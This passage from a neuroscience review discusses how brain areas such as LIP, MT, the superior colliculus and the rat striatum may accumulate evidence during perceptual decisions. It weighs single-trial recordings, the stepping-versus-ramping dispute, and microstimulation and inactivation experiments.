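LIP neurons behave differently in different tasks. When a monkey searches for the odd item among several objects, they first respond to any object in their response field and then signal whether it is the odd one out. Models of visual search treat this signal as evidence, which neurons in other areas accumulate. Schall asks how the same neurons could supply evidence in one task and add it up in another. Training may partly explain this. In monkey J, the neurons' bias towards the red target grew as the monkey practised the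 response-time version, so their role was not fixed. Even if LIP neurons accumulate evidence in one task, we cannot assume that they do so in general.

It is also uncertain when the accumulation starts. MT neurons begin to distinguish directions of motion about 100 milliseconds after the dots appear, but firing rates in LIP begin to reflect the evidence only after about 200 milliseconds. Visual signals normally reach LIP in under 100 milliseconds, so travel time does not easily explain the gap. Schall suspects that a brief dip in LIP activity when the dots appear hides the true start of the accumulation.

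Schall also warns against confusing the bound in a model with the firing rate that an experimenter measures when the monkey responds. In simulations of many similar accumulators working together, the measured level matched the bound only when they all rose at highly correlated rates. The measured level was below the bound if the fastest accumulators triggered the response and above it if the slowest did. A common final rate is therefore weaker evidence for a bound than it appears, and the bound may not equal the 69 or 50 spikes per second in the recordings.

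Experiments on speed and accuracy conflict most directly with the models. In the standard models, greater accuracy requires a higher bound, so the neurons should reach higher firing rates. Three laboratories trained monkeys to favour either speed or accuracy and recorded from LIP and four other brain areas. None found robust evidence of the predicted increase, and all found a clear tendency towards lower rates when accuracy earned the reward.

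A weaker urgency signal could explain part of this result, because it would make the monkey slower and more accurate without raising the bound. This is consistent with the finding that when monkeys chose among four directions of motion instead of two, rates in LIP started lower but reached the same final level. But weaker urgency alone does not explain why the final rate should be lower. Schall also notes that analyses of many other data sets have raised doubts about how generally urgency signals occur.

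Schall recommends fitting models to behaviour and neural activity at the same time. Kira and colleagues did this in part by taking most of their model's values from recordings. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* reports a fuller attempt, in which a single accumulator had to account for both the rats' choices and the activity of neurons in one region. The model was fitted separately to three regions. For the median neuron, it explained 91 per cent of the variation in the average response over time in the frontal orienting fields, 87 per cent in the anterior dorsal striatum and 68 per cent in the posterior parietal cortex. It also closely reproduced how the rats' choices depended on the stimulus. These fits make it more plausible that activity in each region reflects a running total. They do not show whether the animal needs a given region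 to choose, or which region computes the total, since neurons that only received a copy could fit just as well.

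## Recordings of single decisions

Averaging over trials removes the random variation in firing, but it also removes everything else that differs from one decision to the next. If a neuron adds up noisy evidence, its firing rate should follow a different wandering path on each trial. The average shows only the trend that these paths share, and it can have a shape that no single trial has.

### How sudden jumps can produce a smooth average

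Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second until its rate jumps to 60 and stays there. The jump is equally likely at any moment between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the dots appear. The table shows ten simulated trials with jumps at 217, 248, 305, 322, 371, 418, 455, 476, 539 and 583 milliseconds.

| Time, in milliseconds | Trials that have jumped | Average rate over the ten trials | Average rate over very many trials |
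|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 300 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| 400 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 500 | 8 | 52 | 50 |
| 600 | 10 | 60 | 60 |

The average climbs steadily, just as it would if the rate rose gradually on every trial. But at 400 milliseconds, when the average is 40, no trial has a rate of 40. Jumps can also produce the effect of motion strength. If the neuron's rate can jump up or down, and stronger motion towards its response field makes upward jumps more common, the average will rise more steeply too.

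One neuron fires too few spikes on one trial to show which account is right. At 400 milliseconds, a 25-millisecond window contains one spike on average. Poisson noise gives this count a variance of 1, and the difference between trials in which the firing rate has jumped and trials in which it hasn't adds only 0.25. Researchers therefore have to compare statistical models of many whole spike trains.

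The answer matters because a neuron that jumps only once per decision cannot store a graded sum. It can at most signal that a total somewhere else has passed a certain level.

### A comparison that favoured jumps

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) analysed 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates rose and fell in the usual way. The dots moved for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the monkey answered half a second after they stopped. The researchers fitted two models to each neuron's spikes without using the monkey's choices.

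In the ramping model, the firing rate starts at a fixed level and moves like the total in a drift-diffusion model, with a slope that depends on the motion. It stops changing if it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once from its starting level to a high or low level, and the motion affects the time and direction of the jump. In both models, the spikes are Poisson noise around the hidden rate.

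Many hidden paths could have produced the same spikes, so the comparison has to average over them. Latimer and colleagues scored the models with the deviance information criterion (DIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises flexibility. The stepping model scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. Among neurons with a difference larger than 10 units, which statisticians usually consider strong, it scored better for 25 and worse for 6. The median difference was 22.1 units in favour of stepping. Two units correspond to one nat of log-likelihood, so this is about 11 nats for a neuron's whole recording. It is not strictly a weight of evidence, because the DIC penalises flexibility differently from a Bayes factor, but Bayes factors also favoured stepping.

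The two models differed most in how they described variability. When strong motion favoured the other target, the neurons' spike counts became less variable over time. The stepping model reproduced this decline, because most trials end at the same low rate, while the ramping model predicted increasing variability. Across all conditions, the stepping model explained 40 per cent of the variation in the variance of the spike counts, while the ramping model did worse than a constant. The stepping model also explained 94 per cent of the variation in average rates, compared with 78 per cent for the ramping model. The direction of the inferred jumps predicted the monkey's choices better than the spike counts did.

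Latimer and colleagues left open the possibility that the brain accumulates evidence when it makes decisions. They pointed out that different neurons might jump at different times during the same decision, so their combined activity would still rise gradually. Alternatively, another area might add up the evidence and send LIP only the result.

### What decided the comparison

In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex …"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that neither interpretation fitted earlier results. If the firing rates of LIP neurons jumped together when the monkey decided, average rates aligned to the eye movement should stay level until just before the movement, but in response-time experiments they rise gradually. In the experiments with shapes, firing rates changed by graded amounts several times within one decision.

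Shadlen and colleagues also objected that the comparison was unfair to the ramping model. The monkey was no more accurate after a full second of motion than after half a second, so it probably used only part of what it saw. They estimated that it accumulated evidence for between 70 and 310 milliseconds, and it could have started at different times on different trials. The stepping model could place its jump at any time, but the ramping model had to start its ramp at a fixed time. A short ramp that starts at an unpredictable time looks more like a jump than like a long ramp with a fixed start.

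Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex …"* that the critics were attacking extrapolations the original paper had not made. The original paper had claimed only that stepping described the spike trains of most of these neurons better than diffusion to a bound did. This is a fair defence of the statistical result, but such a result depends on the exact version of each model, and the ramping model had a feature that put it at a disadvantage.

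Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, identified the feature, which is that the ramping model had an upper bound but nothing to stop a falling rate before it reached zero. Real LIP neurons usually level off at about 10 spikes per second when strong motion favours the other target. If a neuron fires five spikes in the last half-second of such a trial, a model with a rate of 10 spikes per second gives them a log-likelihood 18 nats higher than a model whose rate has fallen to 0.1. That is a difference of 36 DIC units from a single trial, more than the median difference for a neuron's whole recording. The fit can avoid such penalties only by making the ramping model's downward slopes too shallow and letting some trials drift up to the bound, which explains why the model predicted too much variability.

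Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this explanation with simulated neurons whose rates followed the ramping model exactly. The original analysis correctly identified all but one of the data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the rates, the same analysis strongly favoured stepping, although the rates still changed by diffusion.

The real neurons showed a similar pattern. The ramping model fitted better for five of the nine neurons whose low rate was under 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31. Latimer and colleagues had also analysed 16 neurons from the response-time experiment published in 2002, and the ramping model had fitted better for four of them. After Zylberberg and Shadlen randomly removed enough spikes to bring the low rates close to zero, it fitted better for eight.

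Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues later revised the stepping and ramping models in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019). They first allowed the spikes in both models to depart from Poisson noise, and stepping still described more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and made its firing rate rise less and less as the hidden total grew. This version described roughly as many neurons as stepping did.

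But the improved ramping model fit many neurons only if its total was very noisy. Strong noise can carry a total from its starting point to the bound almost at once, which looks much like a jump. Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that the two descriptions may be less distinct than their names suggest.

The dispute bears on whether single neurons can hold a running sum. Resolving it wouldn't show whether the sum is in log-odds, because in both models the effect of each motion strength is fitted to the spikes, regardless of its value as evidence. Resolving it also wouldn't show whether the sum stops at a bound, because a firing rate that stays high could reflect a finished decision in either model.

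### Recording many neurons during one decision

Recording many neurons at once makes it easier to separate their common signal from the noise of individual neurons. A neuron firing at 20 spikes per second produces an average of one spike in 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of one. Twenty such neurons with independent noise produce an average of 20 spikes in total, with a standard deviation of 4.5. But neighbouring neurons in LIP often have different response fields, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains, so researchers could rarely record many that shared a response field. Long probes with hundreds of recording sites made such recordings possible.

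In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024), Steinemann, Stine and colleagues used such probes in two monkeys that judged random dots and answered when ready. In eight sessions they recorded 1,084 LIP neurons, between 54 and 203 at a time, over 17,826 trials. They reduced each recording to a single signal, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity.

The researchers chose the weights in several ways. One was to find the weights that made the signal closest to a straight line rising from shortly after the dots appeared until just before the eye movement. Another, principal component analysis, found the combination of neurons that captured the most variation in the average rates. A third averaged only the neurons with one of the targets in their response fields, which made up 9 to 21 per cent of the neurons in most sessions. All three produced similar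 signals on the same trials. Averaged over trials, the signals had the familiar slopes, but the signals from single trials wandered up and down and gradually spread apart.

Steinemann and colleagues compared this spread with two mathematical properties of a sum of independent samples. Its variance grows in proportion to time. And if s is an earlier time and t a later one, the correlation between the totals at those times is

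√(s/t)

because the later total contains the earlier one plus new, independent noise. The correlation between the totals after 50 and 200 milliseconds should therefore be 0.5, and between those after 150 and 200 milliseconds it should be 0.87. The researchers checked both properties during the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation in 5,927 trials with coherences of 0 or 3.2 per cent. The variance grew almost as predicted, then more slowly, as it should if a bound and the impossibility of negative firing rates limit the spread. The correlations closely followed the theory, after an allowance for smoothing and one adjustable value for noise unrelated to diffusion.

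These properties do not rule out jumps. Suppose the signal makes a single jump of one unit, up or down with equal probability, at a random time, with every time in the interval equally likely. Its variance at any time equals the probability that the jump has already happened, so it also grows in proportion to time. The correlation between two times is again √(s/t). The two tests show that successive changes in the signal are uncorrelated, which is true of both processes.

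The signal's link to behaviour is better evidence against a single jump shared by all the neurons just before the answer. Steinemann and colleagues studied this link in trials with weak motion and response times of at least 670 milliseconds. Among trials with the same motion strength and direction, when the signal was higher, the monkey was more likely to choose the corresponding target and, when it did, chose it faster. Both relations appeared soon after 200 milliseconds and grew stronger over the next 300. If the neurons had stayed in a neutral state until a shared jump at the end, the early signal would have predicted neither choice nor response time.

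If the signal is a running total, knowing its value at 550 milliseconds should also make its value at 400 milliseconds of little further use in predicting the decision. Controlling for the later signal did sharply reduce the predictive power of the earlier one, significantly so in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some predictive power remained, but simulations suggested that this was expected when researchers record only a small sample of the relevant neurons.

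A statistical decoder using the recorded neurons predicted the monkeys' choices about as accurately as one using simulated totals from a drift-diffusion model fitted to their behaviour. This is close to the best performance one could expect, because the final choice also depends on noise that arrives after the prediction. But Steinemann and colleagues did not estimate how much of the motion's effect on behaviour passes through the signal. Their tests of choice and response time compared trials with equal motion, so they address only variation that differences in motion do not explain.

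The study strongly supports gradual addition at the population level. Individual neurons might still jump at different times, as long as the shared evidence influenced the jumps. The results are also consistent with a bound, because the average signals for different motion strengths came together just before the monkey chose the corresponding target. They provide no information about log-odds, because the researchers rescaled the signal in each session and all the evidence came from moving dots.

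### From evidence to an answer within LIP

The same recordings contained a possible source of the evidence. Steinemann and colleagues found 51 LIP neurons that preferred leftward motion and 26 that preferred rightward motion, all with the dots themselves in their response fields. These neurons began to distinguish the directions about 100 milliseconds after the dots appeared, roughly 100 milliseconds earlier than the neurons that represented a target. Their activity was weakly related to the monkey's choice, and the relation did not strengthen with time.

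The difference in activity between the leftward and rightward neurons correlated with the later activity of the target neurons, as one would expect if the target neurons were adding up that difference. This makes it more plausible that LIP itself does the addition. It may also help explain the delay that puzzled Schall, since evidence seems to reach LIP well before the target neurons reflect it. But the correlation could also arise if both groups received signals from another area that did the addition.

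The stopping rule may depend on another area. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports simultaneous recordings from LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. According to a summary by Steinemann and colleagues, features of the total in LIP were related to bursts of activity in the colliculus, including the final burst before the eye movement. A bound could therefore be a condition for triggering a burst in the colliculus rather than a limit on the firing of LIP neurons.

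A single total may also appear only in tasks where one eye movement both ends the decision and reports the choice. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated these two roles in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. Their monkeys looked at a neutral target when they had finished deciding, and only later looked at a target that showed which direction they had chosen. LIP used distinct but coordinated representations in this task, so the one-dimensional signal in the ordinary task need not be the only way LIP can represent a decision.

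### Different dynamics in different regions

*Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* assumes an accumulator and estimates its properties, instead of first extracting a signal and then checking whether it behaves like a sum. The data included 37,179 choices by 11 rats doing the click task, and 141 neurons whose activity differed between left and right choices.

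The model is an extended version of the one that Brunton and colleagues fitted to choices alone. If a is the running total, its average change over a short time dt is

da = λa dt + right clicks − left clicks

A negative λ makes the total leak away over time, and a positive λ amplifies it. Over half a second, for example, the effect of a click grows by a factor of 2.7 if λ is 2 per second, and shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size if λ is −2 per second. Each neuron's firing rate varies with the total, with a slope specific to that neuron and a baseline that changes with time.

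The best-fitting values differed between regions:

| | Frontal orienting fields | Posterior parietal cortex | Anterior dorsal striatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 68 | 25 | 48 |
| Behaviour of the total | Feeds its own growth and has a low bound | Leaks | Leaks, but is close to a perfect sum |
| Clicks with the most influence | Early | Late | Slightly more influence for late clicks |
| Apparent changes of mind | Rarest | Intermediate | Most frequent |

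An apparent change of mind occurs when the total inferred from the neurons crosses the choice criterion. These changes often seemed to correct an early lean toward the wrong choice. In the striatum recordings, for example, the rats were right on 85 per cent of trials with such a change and 76 per cent of trials without one.

The low bound in the frontal orienting fields raises the problem of jumps again, because a total that grows faster as it gets larger and soon stops at a bound is hard to distinguish from a signal that only shows which side is ahead. An earlier analysis of the same neurons concluded that they show only which side is ahead. The clicks in this task rarely change which side that is, so the data cannot easily separate the two possibilities.

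None of the three regions had the same dynamics as the model that best described the choices alone. In that model, most of the noise came with the clicks, while the models that included neural activity had more noise in the starting point and in the total. The researchers suggest that noise within each region might average out across the brain, and that a region with a leak and a region that amplifies early evidence could balance each other. Such a balance is mathematically possible, at least approximately. If one total grows at a rate of 1 per second and another leaks at the same rate, a suitable weighted sum of the two gives all the clicks in a one-second sound nearly equal influence, with the first and last clicks counting 13 per cent more than those in the middle.

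But each region's data came from different rats, so differences between animals might explain part of the result, although the leak estimated from choices alone did not differ significantly between the groups. The recordings also contained at most five neurons at a time, which limits what they can show about a shared total. In the striatum, a model in which each neuron had its own noisy total fitted better than one with a shared total.

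The study tests for both addition and a bound by estimating the leak and the bound from the data. It does not test for log-odds, because it measures the total in clicks.

### The moment of commitment

A decision-maker that has reached a bound should ignore further evidence, even if the stimulus continues. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment a bound is reached in the activity of hundreds of neurons, recorded at once from the frontal cortex and striatum of rats doing the click task (*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*). At first, the clicks largely determined how the population's activity changed. The activity then evolved mostly under its own dynamics, and a different combination of neurons changed.

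Luo and colleagues proposed that the rat commits to its choice at the transition. They built a version of the drift-diffusion model in which the relation between the total and each neuron's firing changes when the total reaches the bound. In this model, the same decision process can produce both ramps and jumps, because a neuron that mainly reflects the total before commitment appears to ramp, while one that mainly reflects the finished choice appears to jump.

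The researchers used the neurons to estimate the time of commitment on each trial. This time varied widely and was not tied to the start of the sound or to the rat's response. Clicks before the estimated time influenced the choice, but later clicks did not. This is more direct evidence for a bound than a common average firing rate, because it links the neural event to how the animal uses new evidence. It does not establish that the bound is a fixed quantity of evidence, since a network like Wang's also becomes insensitive to evidence once it settles into an attractor. It also does not show that the total is in log-odds.

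*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* analyzes recordings from a monkey brain area involved in planning movements. The monkeys judged whether a checkerboard contained more red or green squares and touched a target to answer. The neurons' firing patterns varied greatly, but a model could account for them by having each neuron respond in its own way to one changing decision variable. The inferred dynamics were again closer to those of an attractor network than to a simple sum. The checkerboard did not change during a trial, so the experiment could not measure how the monkeys weighted earlier and later evidence.

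### Signals across the whole brain

Most of these experiments began with regions that researchers already suspected of accumulating evidence. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) instead reports recordings from 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right.

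Signals about the pattern appeared briefly in the visual areas, then spread to regions of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity rose gradually and also reflected the choice. Activity related to the coming movement was present almost everywhere. A signal that predicts the choice is therefore weak evidence that the area containing it adds up evidence.

The survey shows where signals about stimuli and choices occur, but not whether any area adds up evidence. The mice saw a single pattern instead of a series of separate pieces of evidence, so the experiment did not test whether equal pieces have equal effects, whether accumulation stops at a bound, or whether neurons represent log-odds.

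## Stimulating and silencing the recorded areas

The running total that researchers record in a brain area may be only a copy that has no effect on the choice. To test this, experimenters change the area's activity and see whether the decisions change. They can add spikes with a weak electric current or suppress them by injecting muscimol, a drug that inhibits nearby neurons.

### What each intervention should do

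The drift-diffusion model predicts that extra spikes from neurons that signal upward motion will act as extra evidence, which accumulates for as long as the current lasts, whereas extra spikes from neurons that report the total should only shift it by a fixed amount.

| Intervention | Change in the model | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulate sensory neurons for one direction | Drift | Large shifts in choices and response times, as if the motion had changed |
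| Stimulate neurons that report the total for one target | Fixed shift in the total | Small shift in choices, relatively larger shift in response times |
| Silence the sensory area | Weaker drift | Lower accuracy, with evidence from all moments losing influence |
| Silence the integrator on both sides | Leak | Early evidence loses influence, and longer viewing helps less |
| Silence the integrator on one side | Lower total for one answer | Bias against that answer |
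| Weaken the stopping mechanism for one target | Higher bound for that target | Fewer and slower choices of it, but greater sensitivity to the evidence |

A bias by itself is weak support for the idea that an area adds up evidence, because an animal would also avoid one side if it lost attention to that side or had difficulty planning movements towards it.

### Stimulating MT and LIP

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) stimulated area MT in two monkeys that judged the direction of moving random dots and answered when ready. Neighbouring MT neurons prefer similar directions, so a 5-microamp current mostly added spikes from neurons that preferred one direction. The current ran during the motion on a random half of the trials. At 15 of 20 sites, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction significantly more often on stimulated trials, and the analysis covers only those 15 sites.

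The monkeys also chose the preferred direction about 40 milliseconds faster. They chose the opposite direction more slowly, by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other, on trials where the current had failed to change the choice. If "down" decisions used only the spikes of "down" neurons, extra "up" spikes would not slow them. The brain therefore seems to subtract one group's activity from the other's, as Gold and Shadlen had proposed, though the slowing does not show what units the total is in.

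When the dots moved in the preferred direction, the current slowed wrong answers by about 45 milliseconds. The basic drift-diffusion model predicts the opposite, because the current should increase the drift and make both right and wrong answers faster. Ditterich and colleagues instead proposed a race between two totals, like the one that Mazurek and colleagues simulated.

Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, applied the same test at 24 LIP sites in two monkeys. They placed one target in the response field of the stimulated neurons and the dots outside it. Stimulation made the monkeys choose that target slightly more often and faster, and choose the other target more slowly. The table gives each effect as the change in coherence that would have produced it.

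| | Shift in choices | Shift in response times |
|---|---|---|
| MT, monkey B | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| MT, monkey N | 27.7% | 17.4% |
| LIP, monkey B | 2.1% | 4.3% for the favoured target, 7.7% for the other |
| LIP, monkey S | 1.0% | 1.7% for the favoured target, 1.6% for the other |

The current in LIP never triggered an eye movement, and on control trials with a single target it changed the average reaction time by less than 2 milliseconds. It therefore seems to have affected the decision rather than the movement.

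Monkey B took part in both experiments. In the best-fitting drift-diffusion model, MT stimulation added drift equal to 9.3 per cent coherence and did not significantly shift the total. LIP stimulation shifted the total by 16.9 per cent of the distance to the bound and did not significantly change the drift. With these values and no net motion, the extra drift would raise the share of choices for the favoured direction from 50 to 67 per cent, and the shift would raise it to 58 per cent. In monkey S, LIP stimulation shifted the total by 4.7 per cent of the distance to the bound.

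Hanks and colleagues also checked whether the size of the shift was plausible. Changing coherence by 10 per cent alters an average MT neuron's firing rate by about 5 spikes per second. In monkey B's LIP neurons, the rate rose by 27 spikes per second between the start of accumulation and the choice. An extra 5 spikes per second would be 18.5 per cent of that rise, close to the fitted value. They call this estimate speculative because nobody measured how many spikes the current added.

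The pattern matches the prediction for neurons that read out the total, but it is harder to explain if these neurons also store it. In a self-exciting network like Wang's, a steady current into one group of neurons accumulates as evidence does, so its effect should look like extra drift. A fixed shift suggests that the stimulated neurons read out a total stored elsewhere, or that the current reached too few neurons to affect their feedback on one another. The current may also have activated connected areas, as Hanks and colleagues acknowledge.

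MT stimulation seems to affect confidence the same way it affects choices. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review, describes an experiment that, like Kiani and Shadlen's, offered monkeys a sure reward. On stimulated trials, the monkeys behaved as if the motion had changed and there was slightly more noise. However, Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015), in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, found that MT stimulation shifted monkeys' choices less when a larger reward was available, so the size of the effect does not depend only on which neurons are stimulated.

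### Silencing MT and LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was identical. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons only 0.54. They then injected muscimol into either LIP or MT in the same two monkeys.

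Silencing MT in six sessions reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Sensitivity returned to normal when the experimenters moved the stimulus outside the affected part of the visual field. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and caused no detectable bias. The reported statistics imply that a true loss of much more than 9 per cent is unlikely.

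The motion came in seven pulses of 150 milliseconds, so Katz and colleagues could estimate the influence of each. Silencing MT reduced the influence of all seven by roughly similar amounts, as a weaker drift would. Silencing LIP did not shift the balance between early and late pulses, although losing an integrator should have shifted it.

The injections did silence neurons in LIP, as electrodes a millimetre away confirmed. When the monkeys could freely choose between two remembered targets, the injections reduced choices of the target on the side opposite the injection by 8.9 per cent on average. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* notes the same contrast in earlier work on monkeys and rodents, where silencing parietal cortex changed free choices but not perceptual judgements.

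Katz and colleagues looked for signs that another area had taken over. Performance did not change systematically within or across sessions. In six more sessions, they put both targets on the side of space that the silenced hemisphere represents, to make it harder for the other hemisphere to help. They again found no clear deficit.

### A deficit that disappears

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find a deficit. They silenced LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, covering by their estimate about 1.5 times as much cortex as earlier experiments. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus delivered an artificial inhibitory receptor to LIP neurons, and another drug activated the receptor. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared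 first.

In the first hundred trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on about 60 per cent of trials when that target was correct, and on 80 to 100 per cent when the other one was. The bias faded gradually and was almost gone after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from session to session.

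The recovery was specific to the task. When the experimenters offered a piece of fruit on each side at the end of a session, two of the monkeys still preferred the one on the unaffected side.

The decline in the initial bias across sessions is less certain for the first monkey, because it received 45 microlitres of muscimol in its first session and usually 20 afterwards. But the bias also declined in the other two monkeys, whose doses were more consistent.

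The early deficit was mainly a bias, and the effects on sensitivity differed between monkeys. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the deficit to a change in prior probability or in the value of a target. A fixed shift in the summed evidence would produce such a bias, but so would inattention to one side, so even this deficit does not show that LIP adds up evidence.

In a 2019 study, Yang Zhou and David Freedman also silenced LIP and found that this impaired decisions more when the visual stimulus lay in the affected part of the visual field than when a response target did. This suggests that LIP helps evaluate the stimulus, which the experiments with only a target in the affected region could not test. According to Jeurissen and colleagues, the biases in the 2019 study were small.

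### Frontal cortex, parietal cortex and striatum in rats

Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, silenced two areas in rats doing the click task. Silencing the frontal orienting fields on both sides reduced performance by 10.3 per cent. The rats could still go to a port that lit up, so the drop was not simply due to a problem with movement.

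In the fitted model, the total now leaked with a time constant of 0.24 seconds, whereas in control sessions it had amplified itself with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds. If the noise comes with the evidence, a total that leaks this fast can never be more accurate than an exact sum over 0.48 seconds. As the model predicts, accuracy barely fell for brief sounds but fell more for longer ones, where decisions depended mostly on late clicks.

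This looks like the loss of an integrator, but silencing only one side made the rats strongly favour the side of the injection. The best-fitting explanation was that they formed choices normally, then reversed about half of their choices of the opposite side. This fitted about 50 nats better than the next-best explanation, that clicks on one side had lost influence. A shift in the accumulated total fitted even worse. Erlich and colleagues concluded that the frontal area may lie on the output path of an accumulator with a long memory. Without that path, the rats might have to rely on another accumulator with a shorter memory.

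Silencing the frontal area at particular moments supports this reading. Yartsev, Hanks and colleagues (2018), in *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation*, compare their results with a 2015 experiment by Timothy Hanks and colleagues, in which silencing the frontal area early in the sound had no effect. An area that stored the total from the start should have been needed then too.

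Yartsev and colleagues found a better candidate in the anterior dorsal striatum. They used light to silence it on one side for half a second at a time:

| Period of silencing | Bias towards the silenced side, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the sound | 0.4 |
| First half of the sound | 10.4 |
| Second half of the sound | 12.9 |
| During the response | 0.9 |

The researchers argue that an integrator must affect the choice, carry a graded total and contribute throughout the evidence period, and that the striatum is the first area known to meet all three conditions. An effect of silencing in both halves of that period is not decisive, because silencing a sensory area would also affect choices in both halves. If the striatum were the only store, silencing it in the second half might erase everything gathered in the first, so one would expect a clearly larger effect than from early silencing.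 The difference was small and not significant. When the researchers silenced both sides with muscimol, the model's noise rose from 32 to 117 squared clicks per second, without a significant change in the leak. These results are compatible with the striatum contributing to accumulation, but they do not establish that the total is stored there.

Silencing parietal cortex had little effect on the click decisions in the experiment by Erlich and colleagues, although it strongly affected free choices. Parietal cortex may instead help to set expectations. *The representation of priors and decisions in the human parietal cortex* describes an experiment in which silencing it made rats' judgements of time intervals depend less on previous trials.

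Other experiments suggest that a wider network is involved. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, researchers used a laser to silence seven cortical areas in mice that compared the numbers of towers on the left and right. They measured how much the mice relied on evidence from different times before and after the laser switched on. This design can distinguish an area that supplies new evidence from one that helps preserve old evidence. Silencing different areas caused deficits with different timescales, which is hard to reconcile with a single integrator.

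### The superior colliculus and the bound

*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* tests the last prediction in the opening table. Monkeys judged the motion of random dots and answered when ready, before and after researchers injected a small amount of muscimol into the superior colliculus on one side. If the drug raised the bound for one target, the monkeys should choose that target less often and more slowly. They should also become more sensitive to motion, because they would wait for more evidence.

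All three effects occurred. The fitted bound for the affected target rose by 31.9 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent after saline injections. Choices of that target took 180 milliseconds longer on average, while simple eye movements to it took only 50 milliseconds longer. Fitting the data also required a small bias in the drift, so a higher bound does not fully explain the results.

Simultaneous recordings from LIP strengthen the case. After the injection, LIP activity rose for longer, and its level before the choice increased from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes per second. This would be expected if the colliculus stopped the decision in response to a total in LIP. But LIP activity would also rise for longer if LIP held only a copy of the total and the colliculus received the original from elsewhere. Jun and colleagues also silenced the colliculus, but found a bias without the other signs of a higher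 bound. The researchers suggest that those monkeys may not have been using a bound on accumulated evidence.

### Why the LIP results disagree

Incomplete silencing could explain part of the disagreement. Katz and colleagues injected an average of 7.4 microlitres of muscimol, at about the same concentration as Jeurissen and colleagues used. When Jeurissen and colleagues injected 8 microlitres in one session, they also saw no effect on behaviour, but that was the monkey's fourth session, when its bias might have faded anyway. Katz and colleagues found no relation between dose and effect within the range they tested. The best test would vary the silenced volume in monkeys that had not yet had a chance to adapt.

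Compensation is the best-supported explanation for the fading bias, since behaviour recovered while the neurons stayed silent. It explains less well why Katz and colleagues found no early deficit. Their monkeys did the task during the injection in 13 of the 21 sessions and might have adapted as the drug spread, whereas Jeurissen's monkeys watched cartoons during the injection. But Katz and colleagues saw no temporary deficit during the injections either. Silencing LIP briefly on randomly chosen trials would leave much less time to adapt. Jeurissen and colleagues cite evidence from MT that compensation can happen within a trial, so even this might not prevent it entirely.

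The tasks also differed. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous moving patterns in Katz's experiment discouraged the monkeys from adding evidence over time. This cannot be the full explanation, because the monkeys used all seven pulses, and Katz and colleagues also found no deficit in a few sessions with ordinary random dots. Testing the same monkeys on both tasks with the same injections would show how much the stimulus matters.

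Redundancy could hide an area's contribution even without adaptation. If two areas keep the same total and nearly all the noise arrives with the evidence, as Brunton and colleagues found for clicks, silencing either area would barely affect accuracy. If each area added its own independent noise and the animal averaged the totals, losing one of four areas would lower sensitivity by 13 per cent, and losing one of six by 9 per cent. Silencing two areas together should then do more damage than the two separate effects combined.

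The remaining possibility is that LIP only reflects a decision made elsewhere. Katz's results favour this view, and the stimulation results count against it unless the current acted through other areas. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* addresses the same problem in MT and the visual area V4 by comparing choice-predicting activity before and after silencing local spikes. A stronger test for LIP would be to stimulate MT while LIP is completely silent. If the current still acted like extra drift from the first trials, the brain would not need LIP to add up the evidence.

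None of these experiments tests whether the total is in log-odds. A future experiment could do so by stimulating LIP while monkeys judge shapes with known weights and the prior odds vary. If the total is in log-odds, a current that exactly cancels the effect of a shape worth 0.3 ban should also cancel the effect of changing the prior odds from 1:1 to 2:1.
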